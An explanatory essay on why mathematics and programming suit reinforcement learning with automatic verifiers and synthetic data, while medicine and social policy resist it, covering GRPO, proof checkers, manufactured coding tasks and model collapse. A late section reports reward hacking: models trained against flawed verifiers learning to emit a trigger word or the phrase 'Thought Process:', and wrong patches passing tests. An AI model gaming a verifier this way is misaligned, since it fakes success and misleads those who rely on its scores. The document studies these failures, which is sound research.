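# Why real-world tasks resist synthetic data and fast checking, compared with mathematics and programming

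## What makes mathematics and programming so easy to practise on?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants and coding agents, first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Its developers can then train it for particular kinds of work by giving it good answers to imitate, or by letting it attempt problems and strengthening whatever led to the successful attempts. The second method, a form of reinforcement learning, needs a large supply of problems and a quick way to check each attempt. Mathematics and programming have both, because a computer can generate thousands of equations or broken programs and check the answers in seconds. Medicine, management, politics and most other work lack at least one of the two.

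In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, describes a "jagged" frontier in which models improve rapidly at mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with a correct answer, but lag in creative and strategic work and in tasks that mix real-world knowledge with context and common sense.

### The training loop

The central part of the loop is a verifier, a procedure that takes a proposed solution and returns a verdict or a score. Proof checkers and software tests are both verifiers. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) formally defines the ideal verifier as a function that takes a problem x and a candidate solution y, always finishes, and returns 1 if and only if y is a valid solution of x. Many real verifiers fall short of this ideal because they accept some bad answers and reject some good ones, but those in a few fields come very close.

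A training environment packages a task with a starting state that the trainer can restore and a way of scoring what the model does. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from the starting state to the result that the verifier scores. An environment can be very small. In *RLVE* (2025), each one consists of a question template, a program that generates problems to fill it, and a program that checks the answers. One environment asks the model to sort a list of numbers, and a longer list makes the problem harder. Another sets Sudoku puzzles and checks the filled grid against the rules of the game, because a puzzle may have many valid solutions and comparing the grid with one stored answer would reject the others.

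Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model against such verifiers: the model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts it towards the attempts the verifier accepts. An older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains the model against the predictions of a second model, which is fitted to people's preferences between pairs of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare the two as statistical problems. Human feedback is hard to learn from because it requires inferring what people value from noisy and conflicting judgements, while a verifier usually gives a cleaner reward but successes may be rare. They add that RLVR covers only outputs that someone can check objectively, and that even there the reward tends to capture a narrow notion of quality.

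Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes one pass of the loop. The trainer draws a batch of problems. The model writes a group of complete attempts at each, say eight or sixteen, while the software records the probability the model gave to every token (a word or piece of a word). The verifier scores each finished attempt. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than its group. The update then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable, with a cap, typically about 20 per cent, on how far it pushes any one token's probability from the recorded value. The updated model writes the next batch of attempts. Writing attempts takes most of the running time, so a field in which they are slow or expensive to produce is at a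 disadvantage regardless of how easily they can be checked.

### One update by hand

Nearly all of Verma's runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Its central formula is short:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model attempts one problem eight times and gets it right twice. The verifier gives 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to each wrong one, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two correct attempts lie 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is therefore (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. That gives

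- each correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58

The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46, so training reinforces each rare success more strongly than it discourages each common failure. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) simplifies the calculation for right-or-wrong rewards. A correct attempt's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right attempts, which here is √(6/2), or 1.73. With one success in eight, it would be √7, or 2.65.

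The formula doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model guessing at random would also get two in eight right on average, and its lucky guesses would receive the same +1.73 as sound reasoning. A question with many possible answers, such as "what is the 40th term of this sequence?", gives better practice because a random guess is much less likely to be right.

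If all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail, because every reward then equals the mean of 0. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so implementations such as the one in *F-GRPO* (2026) add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero. The model generates eight full attempts, but the update contains no information about the problem.

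Often, every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails. If a model solves a given problem a quarter of the time, about 10% of groups of eight attempts will be unanimous in this way. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, about 92% will be, nearly all of them complete failures. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) notes that unanimous groups become more frequent as training goes on, because the model comes to solve easy problems every time while still failing hard ones. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated with relative test performance at −0.86, so more such failures accompanied worse performance. The correlation alone doesn't show that these failures caused the worse performance, because a weaker model would also fail more problems outright.

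In his first serious run, Verma gave a small model a task far beyond its ability. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps, so the model learnt nothing even though the verifier worked. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) amplifies successes that already occur occasionally, so Verma fixed the problem by starting with an easier task.

### What a field must offer

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five features of a task that make this loop work. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth), a check takes seconds (fast), many checks can run at once (scalable), the verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality (low noise), and the score ranks many solutions to the same problem by quality (continuous reward). Wei's example of a task with all five comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests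 thousands of candidate solutions. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. An arrangement either fits or does not, and among those that fit, a smaller outer hexagon is better. Most benchmarks lack the fifth feature, as Wei concedes, but a trainer can approximate it by averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples.

Karpathy gives three conditions for a model to be able to practise a task. The environment must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. He contrasts this with an older test for automation, which was whether a programmer could specify the task step by step, as with bookkeeping. Neural networks can learn tasks that nobody knows how to specify this way, provided that a program can score the results.

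In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel adds another property, "grindability". A task is grindable if a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a deterministic, replayable copy of the situation. Patel uses the idea to help explain why, on his account, AI has progressed much more slowly at office computer work than at coding. Much of that work, such as ordering goods or booking a venue through a website, is easy to check. But while a thousand coding agents can each work in an identical copy of the same software project, a thousand agents cannot rehearse the same purchase on Amazon's live site, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel also mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data, so the case does not isolate the effect of grindability. It does show a gap in Wei's account,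 which treats the ability to verify a solution as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment, since a developer who can easily check a purchase may still have nowhere for agents to practise it.

The three lists overlap heavily, and five conditions cover them:

1. Agreement: informed people agree on what counts as success.
2. Faithful verdict: an automatic verifier exists, and its score tracks that success.
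3. Speed: the verdict arrives in seconds or minutes.
4. Replay: the trainer can restore the starting state exactly and copy it for many attempts at once.
5. Spread: different attempts at the same task earn different scores.

Agreement has to come before the verifier, since *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate where people disagree about the right answer. It returns one verdict for each answer, and that verdict contradicts somebody. Training also searches for whatever scores well, so *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a verifier to stay sound when a model optimises against it, and holds that such verifiers exist today only for proof checking, program execution and the rules of games. Spread depends on the model as much as on the task, as Verma's 156 steps show.

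### Four tasks against the checklist

| | Proof in Lean | Software bug with tests | New diet | Election campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem formally | Mostly; the tests stand in for what the user wanted | Partial; weight, comfort and lifespan may point different ways | Yes; the rules define the winner |
| Faithful verdict | Almost perfect | Good, with some errors | Weak without a large trial | Exact about who won, poor about why |
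| Speed | Usually seconds | Seconds to minutes, sometimes longer | Years | Months |
| Replay | Unlimited copies | Unlimited copies | New volunteers, but never the same body twice | None |
| Spread | Pass or fail; hard theorems give only failures | Pass or fail, or the number of tests passed | Small effects amid large differences between people | One result and nothing to set beside it |

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, then accepts or rejects the whole proof. A developer can run attempts at the same theorem on a thousand machines and have every one checked by the same rules. On a hard theorem, however, the scores may not distinguish better attempts from worse ones, because every attempt may fail and a proof with one faulty line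 scores the same as nonsense.

Fixing a software bug comes close to this standard. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives coding agents a series of changes to make to one project. The tests for a typical step run on a copy of the agent's work in a separate container (a sealed-off computing environment). The agent earns 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. Most of the verifiers also re-test behaviour from earlier steps, so an agent generally cannot pass if it breaks what already worked. These checks are only relatively fast, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running the tests as an important bottleneck in training coding agents. Tests also accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. Still, a developer can restore the project to its broken state as often as needed.

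Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Researchers can recruit many volunteers at once, but the volunteers differ in age, genes and honesty about what they ate, so testing them together isn't equivalent to running identical attempts in parallel. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, which is the closest medicine comes to an identical copy. Such a trial produces one comparison after years, while a coding environment produces thousands in an afternoon.

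The election campaign is hard to practise on for a different reason, which is that it can't be rerun. Nobody disputes what winning means, and officials count the votes carefully. But under the GRPO formula, the mean of a group of one equals its single reward, so the advantage is zero whether the candidate wins or loses. Other algorithms avoid this by training a second network, a critic, to predict the reward an attempt should earn, but the critic also has to learn from many comparable attempts. Patel's own examples include winning an election, building a business and winning court cases. In each, nobody can vary the actions thousands of times in parallel to find out which ones worked.

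### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking an answer in mathematics or programming is often easier than finding one, which may be part of the reason these fields suit this training. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives an extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers a general reason, which is that producing a solution involves searching a vast space of possibilities and judging one does not. Any verifier can serve as a solver by testing candidates one after another, so the gap between the two is the effort of searching. P versus NP is the question of whether a clever method can always avoid that search. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly.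 Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

P versus NP is a poor guide to work in general, though, because NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Participants in a forum debate on AI safety raised this objection, pointing out that anybody can write a program that eventually halts, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will. In this case, they argued, producing is trivial and checking is impossible.

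The defenders replied that nobody needs to judge arbitrary programs. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject any that is too hard to follow, or require a proof with it. Extra evidence like this can make checking much faster. For example, there is no known quick way to confirm that a huge number is the product of exactly two primes unless the checker is also given the primes. But the reply assumes that the supplier has no reason to deceive. A supplier who gains from deception will search for cases that look simple but aren't, and training a model against a verifier can amount to the same search.

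The debate also covered computer security, where the two sides were largely answering different questions. Confirming a particular hole in a program is usually easy once someone has pointed to it, but confirming that there are no holes is very hard. A checker can inspect a reported flaw, just as it can inspect a completed Sudoku grid or a pair of factors, because each is a single object. "This code is secure" and "this diet is good for people" are claims about a great many cases, most of which nobody has seen. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that chemists could synthesise thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

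Wei lists some tasks that are easier to check than to do and others that are not. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in language models. In the study, 37 models solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged one another's answers, and the researchers calculated how much more often the accepted answers were right than the unfiltered ones. Filtering improved accuracy most on Sudoku, logic puzzles, and school and competition mathematics. It helped less on questions of general and scientific knowledge, since a model needs much the same knowledge to check such an answer as to give it. The models, none above 72 billion parameters, are now old and their scores out of date, but this explanation does not depend on how capable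 they were.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had got those steps right. This is weak evidence that checking is easier than solving in harder mathematics, because a checker that approved every step would already match the rate at which the models got steps right.

In programming the advantage may be shrinking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that today's coding agents can easily generate complex candidate solutions, and that checking them reliably is now the harder problem. Wei's remedy for laborious checks is to do much of the work in advance. Reading unfamiliar code to see whether it works is tedious, but once someone has written tests with good coverage, every later attempt can be checked quickly. An answer key does the same for a competition problem. Mathematics and programming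 had accumulated large stocks of tests and answer keys before anyone trained a language model on either subject, whereas most tasks collected from real-world use come without a verifier, according to *Veritas* (2026).

Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. This is a sound rule of thumb, but no measurement supports the proportionality, since Wei gives neither ease nor verifiability a scale and does not weight his five properties. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assigns verifiability a number between 0 and 1, but that number is an assumption in a model of human effort, not an estimate from data. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. He also observes that a benchmark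 without his first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so the record contains few cases that could count against him. For tasks that fail the checklist, Karpathy sees two remaining routes: imitating people and generalising from the tasks that pass. Patel regards the strength of that generalisation as an open empirical question.

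## How do mathematics and programming manufacture their own training data, and why can other fields not?

Few existing mathematical problems and answers are in a form that a proof checker can read. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, holds more than 255,000 proofs according to *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), while recent theorem provers have trained on millions of statements. Developers fill the gap with synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program or a model produces, rather than ones recorded from people or the world. Their pipelines pair a generator that may often be wrong with a check whose result doesn't depend on the generator.

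### From random diagrams to checked proofs

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for plane geometry, needed no problems written by humans. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program draws random constructions, such as a triangle with its altitudes. A deduction engine then applies the rules of geometry and algebra until nothing new follows. For each conclusion, the software traces which starting facts it depends on. Those facts, the conclusion and the steps between them make an exercise with a complete solution. Nearly a billion random starting points produced more than 100 million distinct theorems with proofs.

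Olympiad geometry is hard largely because a proof may need a point or line that isn't in the problem. The traceback also produces examples of such proofs. When a proof uses a point that doesn't appear in its conclusion, the software moves that point from the problem to the solution, so the model has to learn to construct it. About 9% of the examples include such a step. A language model trained from scratch on the full set of examples, working with the deduction engine, solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier method solved 10. When trained on a fifth of the data, it still solved 21.

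AlphaProof, which DeepMind built for other olympiad mathematics, starts from problems that people have written, because proving has no single opening position, like that of chess, from which self-play can reach everything else. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe the loop:

1. Translation: a language model turns about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.
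2. Search: a scheduler picks a statement and tells the prover, at random, either to prove it or to disprove it. The prover tries out sequences of tactics, which are short commands that each advance a proof by a step.
3. Check: Lean runs each tactic and rejects the invalid ones, and its kernel checks the finished proof.
4. Retraining: the network learns from its successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with a tenth of human-written ones. Failed attempts are thrown away.

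The scheduler then favours problems that the prover solves on only some attempts, because a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails.

Translation is the least reliable stage. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors matter little during training, because the prover can still train on a mistranslated problem. Suppose the original asks for a proof that n² + n is always even, and the translator writes n² + n + 1 by mistake. The prover can disprove the new statement by setting n to 0, and Lean can check the disproof.

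When somebody wants the answer to a problem stated in ordinary language, the formal version has to match it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit of miniF2F, a standard benchmark of competition problems, that found systematic discrepancies between the informal problems and their Lean versions. Lean can't detect these discrepancies because it checks proofs only against the formal statement. When DeepMind entered AlphaProof in the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, and together with a successor to AlphaGeometry it reached a silver medallist's score.

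Producing the problems took more computing than training on them. Hubert and colleagues estimate that the translation took the equivalent of about 100,000 days on one of Google's AI chips, and the main training loop about 80,000.

Later groups have built such corpora with far fewer resources. *Beyond the Library* (2026) lists 8 million synthetic statements and proofs for DeepSeek-Prover and 1.64 million statements for Goedel, two openly available provers. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with small open models. Their translator turns a problem into a Lean statement, another pass turns that statement back into ordinary language, and the pipeline discards it if the result disagrees with the original problem. An existing prover then attempts most of the surviving statements twice, and an example enters the corpus if Lean accepts either attempt. The researchers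 also sorted Lean's error messages into seven types and had a language model write easier versions of the failed problems, aimed at the step that had gone wrong. This gave them about 800,000 verified examples.

They wanted more examples than that, but running Lean on every new one would have taken too much computation. Instead they generated variants of the verified statements, had their own prover write one proof for each, and checked only that the proof referred to the right statement. When they later ran Lean on a random 2,000 of these proofs, 87.8% passed, so they accepted about one faulty proof in eight to get a corpus of roughly 2 million. Their 4-billion-parameter model then proved 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts each, compared with 82.4% for a DeepSeek prover about 167 times its size. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unchecked proofs, because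 the two systems differ in many other ways.

Even with a strict checker, faults in the surrounding software can let invalid proofs through. Kripner and Straka rebuilt an AlphaProof-style loop from open components and found that the program connecting their prover to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs. They now export every proof as a separate file and check it again. Their prover is far weaker than AlphaProof, but it used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Other provers are much stronger. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that its system proved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, within nine hours, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits two other systems with proving all 12.

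### Breaking software that works

A coding exercise needs a fault and a test that detects it. *SWE-smith* (2025), a large collection of manufactured coding tasks, starts from open-source projects that already run:

1. Install the project in a container, run its tests and record which ones pass.
2. Plant a fault, for example by rewriting a function, deleting a condition or undoing a past repair.
3. Run the tests again, and keep the fault only if a test that used to pass now fails.
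4. Have a language model write the bug report that a user might have sent.
5. Give an agent the broken project and the report. It succeeds if the failing tests pass again and the others still do.

Rerunning the tests filters out inserted faults that no test detects. Each remaining task is known to be solvable, because the original code passes all the tests the task depends on. A developer who collects real bug reports must first establish that each fault exists and can be fixed.

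However, the exercise is only as good as the project's tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports an experiment in which an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Asking a model to write better tests isn't a dependable fix, because 61.9% of the repair tests that a model wrote in the same experiment were defective and rejected the correct patch.

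*Absolute Zero* (2025) does not use an existing project. One model makes up a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The same model must then work out whichever of the three is hidden. It also earns a reward for setting tasks that it solves only some of the time.

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) automates the step above that, inventing the kinds of task. From about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", a language model writes the code for training environments, eight per keyword. The model then reviews the code and the questions, and environments that fail can be revised. Next, it attempts problems at five levels of difficulty. The researchers keep an environment only if success falls as the difficulty rises, which removes tasks that are trivial or impossible. Of around 800 candidates, 418 environments passed, and the team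 drew 16,000 training problems from them.

The researchers trained a small model in three ways to measure the benefit of running generated code. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, the model scored 65.9% before training. Training against the generated verifiers raised this to 75.2%, and training against reference answers computed by generated code raised it to 74.9%. When the reference answers came from the language model's own written reasoning, the score reached only 68.8%. Almost all the benefit over model-written answers therefore came from running code, whether the code checked a solution or calculated one. On a harder version of the benchmark, the three methods scored within half a point of each other, at about 14%, where always giving the most common answer scores 13%. The advantage of running code is therefore well supported only on the easier benchmark.

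Variety also mattered. With the total held at about 16,000 problems, training on 400 environments gave a score of 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 71.2% for 25 environments. A program can produce endless versions of one puzzle, but these help less than new kinds of puzzle.

### Computation and observation

He et al. removed keywords that didn't suit rule-based checking. The remaining keywords concern topics such as sorting, logic, networks and scheduling, where the rules of the task determine the answer. In one environment, the software fills a grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the route from the top left corner to the bottom right with the smallest total, moving only right or down. The answer for the four-by-four grid printed in the paper is 24. Nobody needed to know that when the software generated the grid, because a few lines of code can compute it.

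A mathematical statement is true or false before anyone looks for a proof, and a computer can in principle find out which, apart from exceptional statements that the axioms leave undecided. A model can therefore propose statements it has no prior information about and still learn from the result.

A model cannot determine whether a new drug works from what it already holds. Suppose it has learned from its training to estimate that a drug helps 60% of patients, when the true figure is 40%. If it invents 1,000 patient records, about 600 will show an improvement. Retraining on those records would leave the estimate within a point or two of 60%, and using a million invented records would only keep it closer to that wrong figure. Records from 200 real patients, of whom about 80 improve, would reveal the error. The invented records have the right format and may be medically plausible in every detail,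 but they contain no new information about the drug.

The general result behind this is the data-processing inequality from information theory. It implies that no calculation on a model's output can add information about the drug that wasn't already in the model. The inequality also holds in mathematics, but there the axioms contain the answer, and a computer can do the work of deriving it.

Synthetic text can still be useful outside mathematics. A model trained on a clinical guideline may still apply it badly, and training it on ten thousand invented cases that use the guideline could help. Synthetic text can also provide translations of textbooks into languages with few medical books, or bring together facts from separate sources. If one study shows that a drug lowers a hormone and another shows that the hormone triggers headaches, a model can combine the two and suggest the drug for headaches.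 That suggestion may be new and valuable, but it's a hypothesis that someone still has to test by giving the drug to people with headaches.

Some experimental evidence suggests that drilling can draw out ability a model already has. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that treats a model's most frequent answer to each problem as correct, with no outside check. It raised one mathematical model's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on a 2024 competition. The size of that gain is doubtful because there are signs that the model had already seen some of the test problems. In one study, every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse in longer runs on larger sets of problems. In one run, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

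Most fields involve both computation and observation. Calculating a dose from a patient's weight, or a tax bill from a set of accounts, is computation once someone has written down the rules, and a developer could generate millions of such exercises. Programming needs observation too, because an interpreter can determine what a program does with a given input but not whether customers will find it useful. The SWE-smith method avoids this question by defining success as the return of the old behaviour. Even in mathematics, computation doesn't settle which theorems are worth proving, and Hubert and colleagues leave mathematical taste as an open problem.

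### How accurate must the filter be?

A pharmaceutical model can generate candidate molecules as quickly as AlphaProof's translator can generate candidate theorems. The fields differ in how they then separate good candidates from bad, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on that step.

Suppose 20% of a generator's candidates are right, and the verifier accepts every right one and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates it keeps all 200 right ones and 8 of the 800 wrong ones, so the kept set is 200 ÷ 208, or 96%, right. If it accepts 30% of the wrong ones, it keeps 240 of them, and the kept set is 200 ÷ 440, or 45%, right. In general,

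share right after filtering = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the share of candidates that are right, a is the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and b is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. With a equal to 1, the formula gives:

| Right before filtering | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong ones | Accepts 10% | Accepts 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 77% |
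| 20% | 96% | 71% | 45% |
| 2% | 67% | 17% | 6% |

In the bottom row, good solutions are rare, as they are for difficult tasks. Even if a verifier accepts only 1% of wrong candidates, a third of the candidates it accepts are wrong. A proof checker still works when good solutions are rare because its false acceptance rate is close to zero.

Rejecting correct answers damages the kept set much less than accepting wrong ones. If the verifier in the first example rejected half of the correct candidates, the kept set would still be 93% correct. The developer would have to generate twice as many candidates to collect the same number of correct ones, which is a minor problem when generation takes little compute.

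Because training repeats this filtering, it matters which wrong answers get through. Assume that the poor filter accepts 30% of wrong answers, and that after each round the model produces right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the kept set. If the verifier's mistakes are random, the share of right answers rises from 20% to 45%, then 74%, then 90%, so a poor filter used repeatedly can work as well as a good one. But if the same kinds of wrong answer always pass, perhaps because they sound confident, then after the first round the model produces only right answers and wrong answers of those kinds. The verifier accepts them all, and the share of right answers stays at 45% in every later round.

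### Training without a filter, and with a faulty one

Without a filter, the share of right answers doesn't improve, and chance errors build up. For example, if a model gives a rare side effect its true probability of 1 in 1,000, and its successor learns from 1,000 of its invented records, there is a 37% chance that none of those records contains the side effect (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A successor fitted exactly to those records would treat the side effect as impossible, so the records it generated would never include it.

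In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive models on text from their predecessors. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly degraded text, a decline researchers call model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports the same decline in two tasks, calculating the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news articles. Using a verifier, even an imperfect one, to select the generated examples prevented the collapse in both.

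The news result shows that verified synthetic data can work outside mathematics and code, because summarising is not a formal task. The filter has to add information about quality that the generator's output doesn't already reflect. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, and finds that retraining can help or harm depending partly on how biased the verifier is and how strictly it selects. For an invented patient record, an informative filter would need information about how real patients respond, but a language model that acts as judge or plays the patient has mostly learnt from the same published material as the generator.

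Experiments on reinforcement learning with noisy verifiers broadly support the arithmetic. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a verifier by a single number, J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The poor filter above has a J of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The paper's mathematical model predicts that random errors mainly slow learning as long as J is above zero, and that learning stops when J reaches zero. Tests on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced that boundary.

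*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports how verifier errors affected training on coding tasks. When the verifier wrongly accepted 5% of bad programs and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones, the highest average test score during training was 0.892. It was 0.869 with both rates at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%. At 50% the verdicts are random, so 0.781 is roughly what this model can reach without useful feedback on correctness. Compared with that baseline, the run with 30% errors gained about four-fifths as much as the run with 5% errors. Most of these figures come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

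Some models also tolerate noisy rewards better than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, still rose from under 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. The similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. However, Qwen models are an unreliable guide to how well models tolerate noise. A mathematical version of Qwen2.5 gained 21 points from random rewards, possibly because its training data already included the benchmark's problems, while other model families gained little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

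Errors that a model can learn to trigger can do far more harm. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, researchers altered the verifier so that it also accepted wrong responses containing the word "python". The model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, against 85.6% with the unaltered verifier. It did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because doing so yielded too little reward. Another experiment used a model judge that could be swayed by phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Both are examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the verifier without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

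Mathematics also has an advantage because its ordinary answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A program that compares text may refuse "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points out that such rejections deprive the model of useful signal, but they don't add wrong answers to the training set. Software tests more often err by accepting wrong answers, as do model judges, which are the usual replacement where no formal check exists.

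Training on a model's own answers can work with a small amount of outside checking. In one study, researchers took a model's most frequent answer as correct only if Lean could verify a proof of it. Training this way led to an average score of 35.4% over nine benchmarks, against 35.6% with the true answers. In another study, researchers obtained correct answers for a fifth of the problems, which prevented collapse when they chose the problems carefully but not when they chose them at random. In drug development, each such answer would be a clinical result, which researchers can't get by generating more candidate molecules.

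## Why is success in a social problem so hard to write down?

The organisers of a drug trial can usually write down in advance which result would count as success, even though the trial may take years. People working on homelessness, crime or an overcrowded hospital often can't. An automatic verifier needs a specification, which is a written definition of success precise enough for a machine to apply. Disagreement, vague words, unspoken standards and unforeseen events can each prevent people from writing one.

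### Four obstacles to a specification

People may disagree about the goal. Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and two suitable patients. One is 30, has waited a year and would gain about 20 years of life. The other is 62, has waited six years and would gain about eight. The younger patient gets the kidney if the rule is to maximise years of life, and the older one gets it if the rule is to reward waiting. A computer can instantly apply either rule, or any weighted mixture of the two, but it can't calculate which weights are right. Someone with authority has to choose them, and the people who lose out may still think the choice is wrong.

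Even where people agree on the goal, their words may not cover every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. It plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or a child's toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of ordinary words their "open texture". His critic Lon Fuller added the case of a military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but hardly what the ban was meant to keep out. A longer definition helps only with the cases its drafters have imagined. Hart also thought the aim itself is unfinished, because until a case like the toy car comes up, nobody has decided how much quiet to give up for children's pleasure.

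Experts also rely on standards they have never put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a familiar face in a crowd without knowing how. Similarly, an experienced manager can tell that a letter refusing a bereaved customer's claim is too cold. But if she wrote down her rules, such as "express sympathy" and "avoid jargon", many letters she would never send could still satisfy them. This obstacle is weaker than it was in Polanyi's day, because neural networks now recognise faces from labelled examples without anyone writing down a rule. A developer could try training a grader on labelled letters in the same way, although a model trained against that grader may learn to exploit its mistakes.

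Finally, even a clear, agreed text may not cover events that nobody foresaw. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. In 1997 the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the idea to private prisons. A government can specify the number of cells and guards, but it can't describe every situation in which a guard might use force and the right response to each. A contractor who keeps any savings has a reason to hire cheaper, less experienced guards, so the prison may get worse even if the contractor follows the contract.

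The theory of incomplete contracts also separates what the parties can observe from what they can prove to a court. Everyone in a prison may know that it has become more violent and still lack evidence that would satisfy a judge. Like a court, an automatic verifier can act only on what somebody has put into a form it can process. Contracts deal with gaps partly by settling who decides when the text gives no answer. A training run usually has nobody in that role, so the verifier has to score thousands of attempts, including kinds its designers never imagined.

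### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that public policy is full of problems that resist definite solutions. They called these "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves, where it is clear what the task is and when it is finished. They listed ten features of wicked problems, which matter to automatic scoring in different ways:

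| Feature of a wicked problem | Effect on automatic scoring |
|---|---|
| It has no definitive statement | Nobody can write a complete specification |
| Nothing marks the point where the work is finished | There is no natural moment to give a score |
| Answers are better or worse, not true or false | Little effect by itself, since scores can be graded |
| No test is immediate or final | The verdict comes late, and later events may overturn it |
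| Every attempt has lasting consequences | Nobody can restore the starting state |
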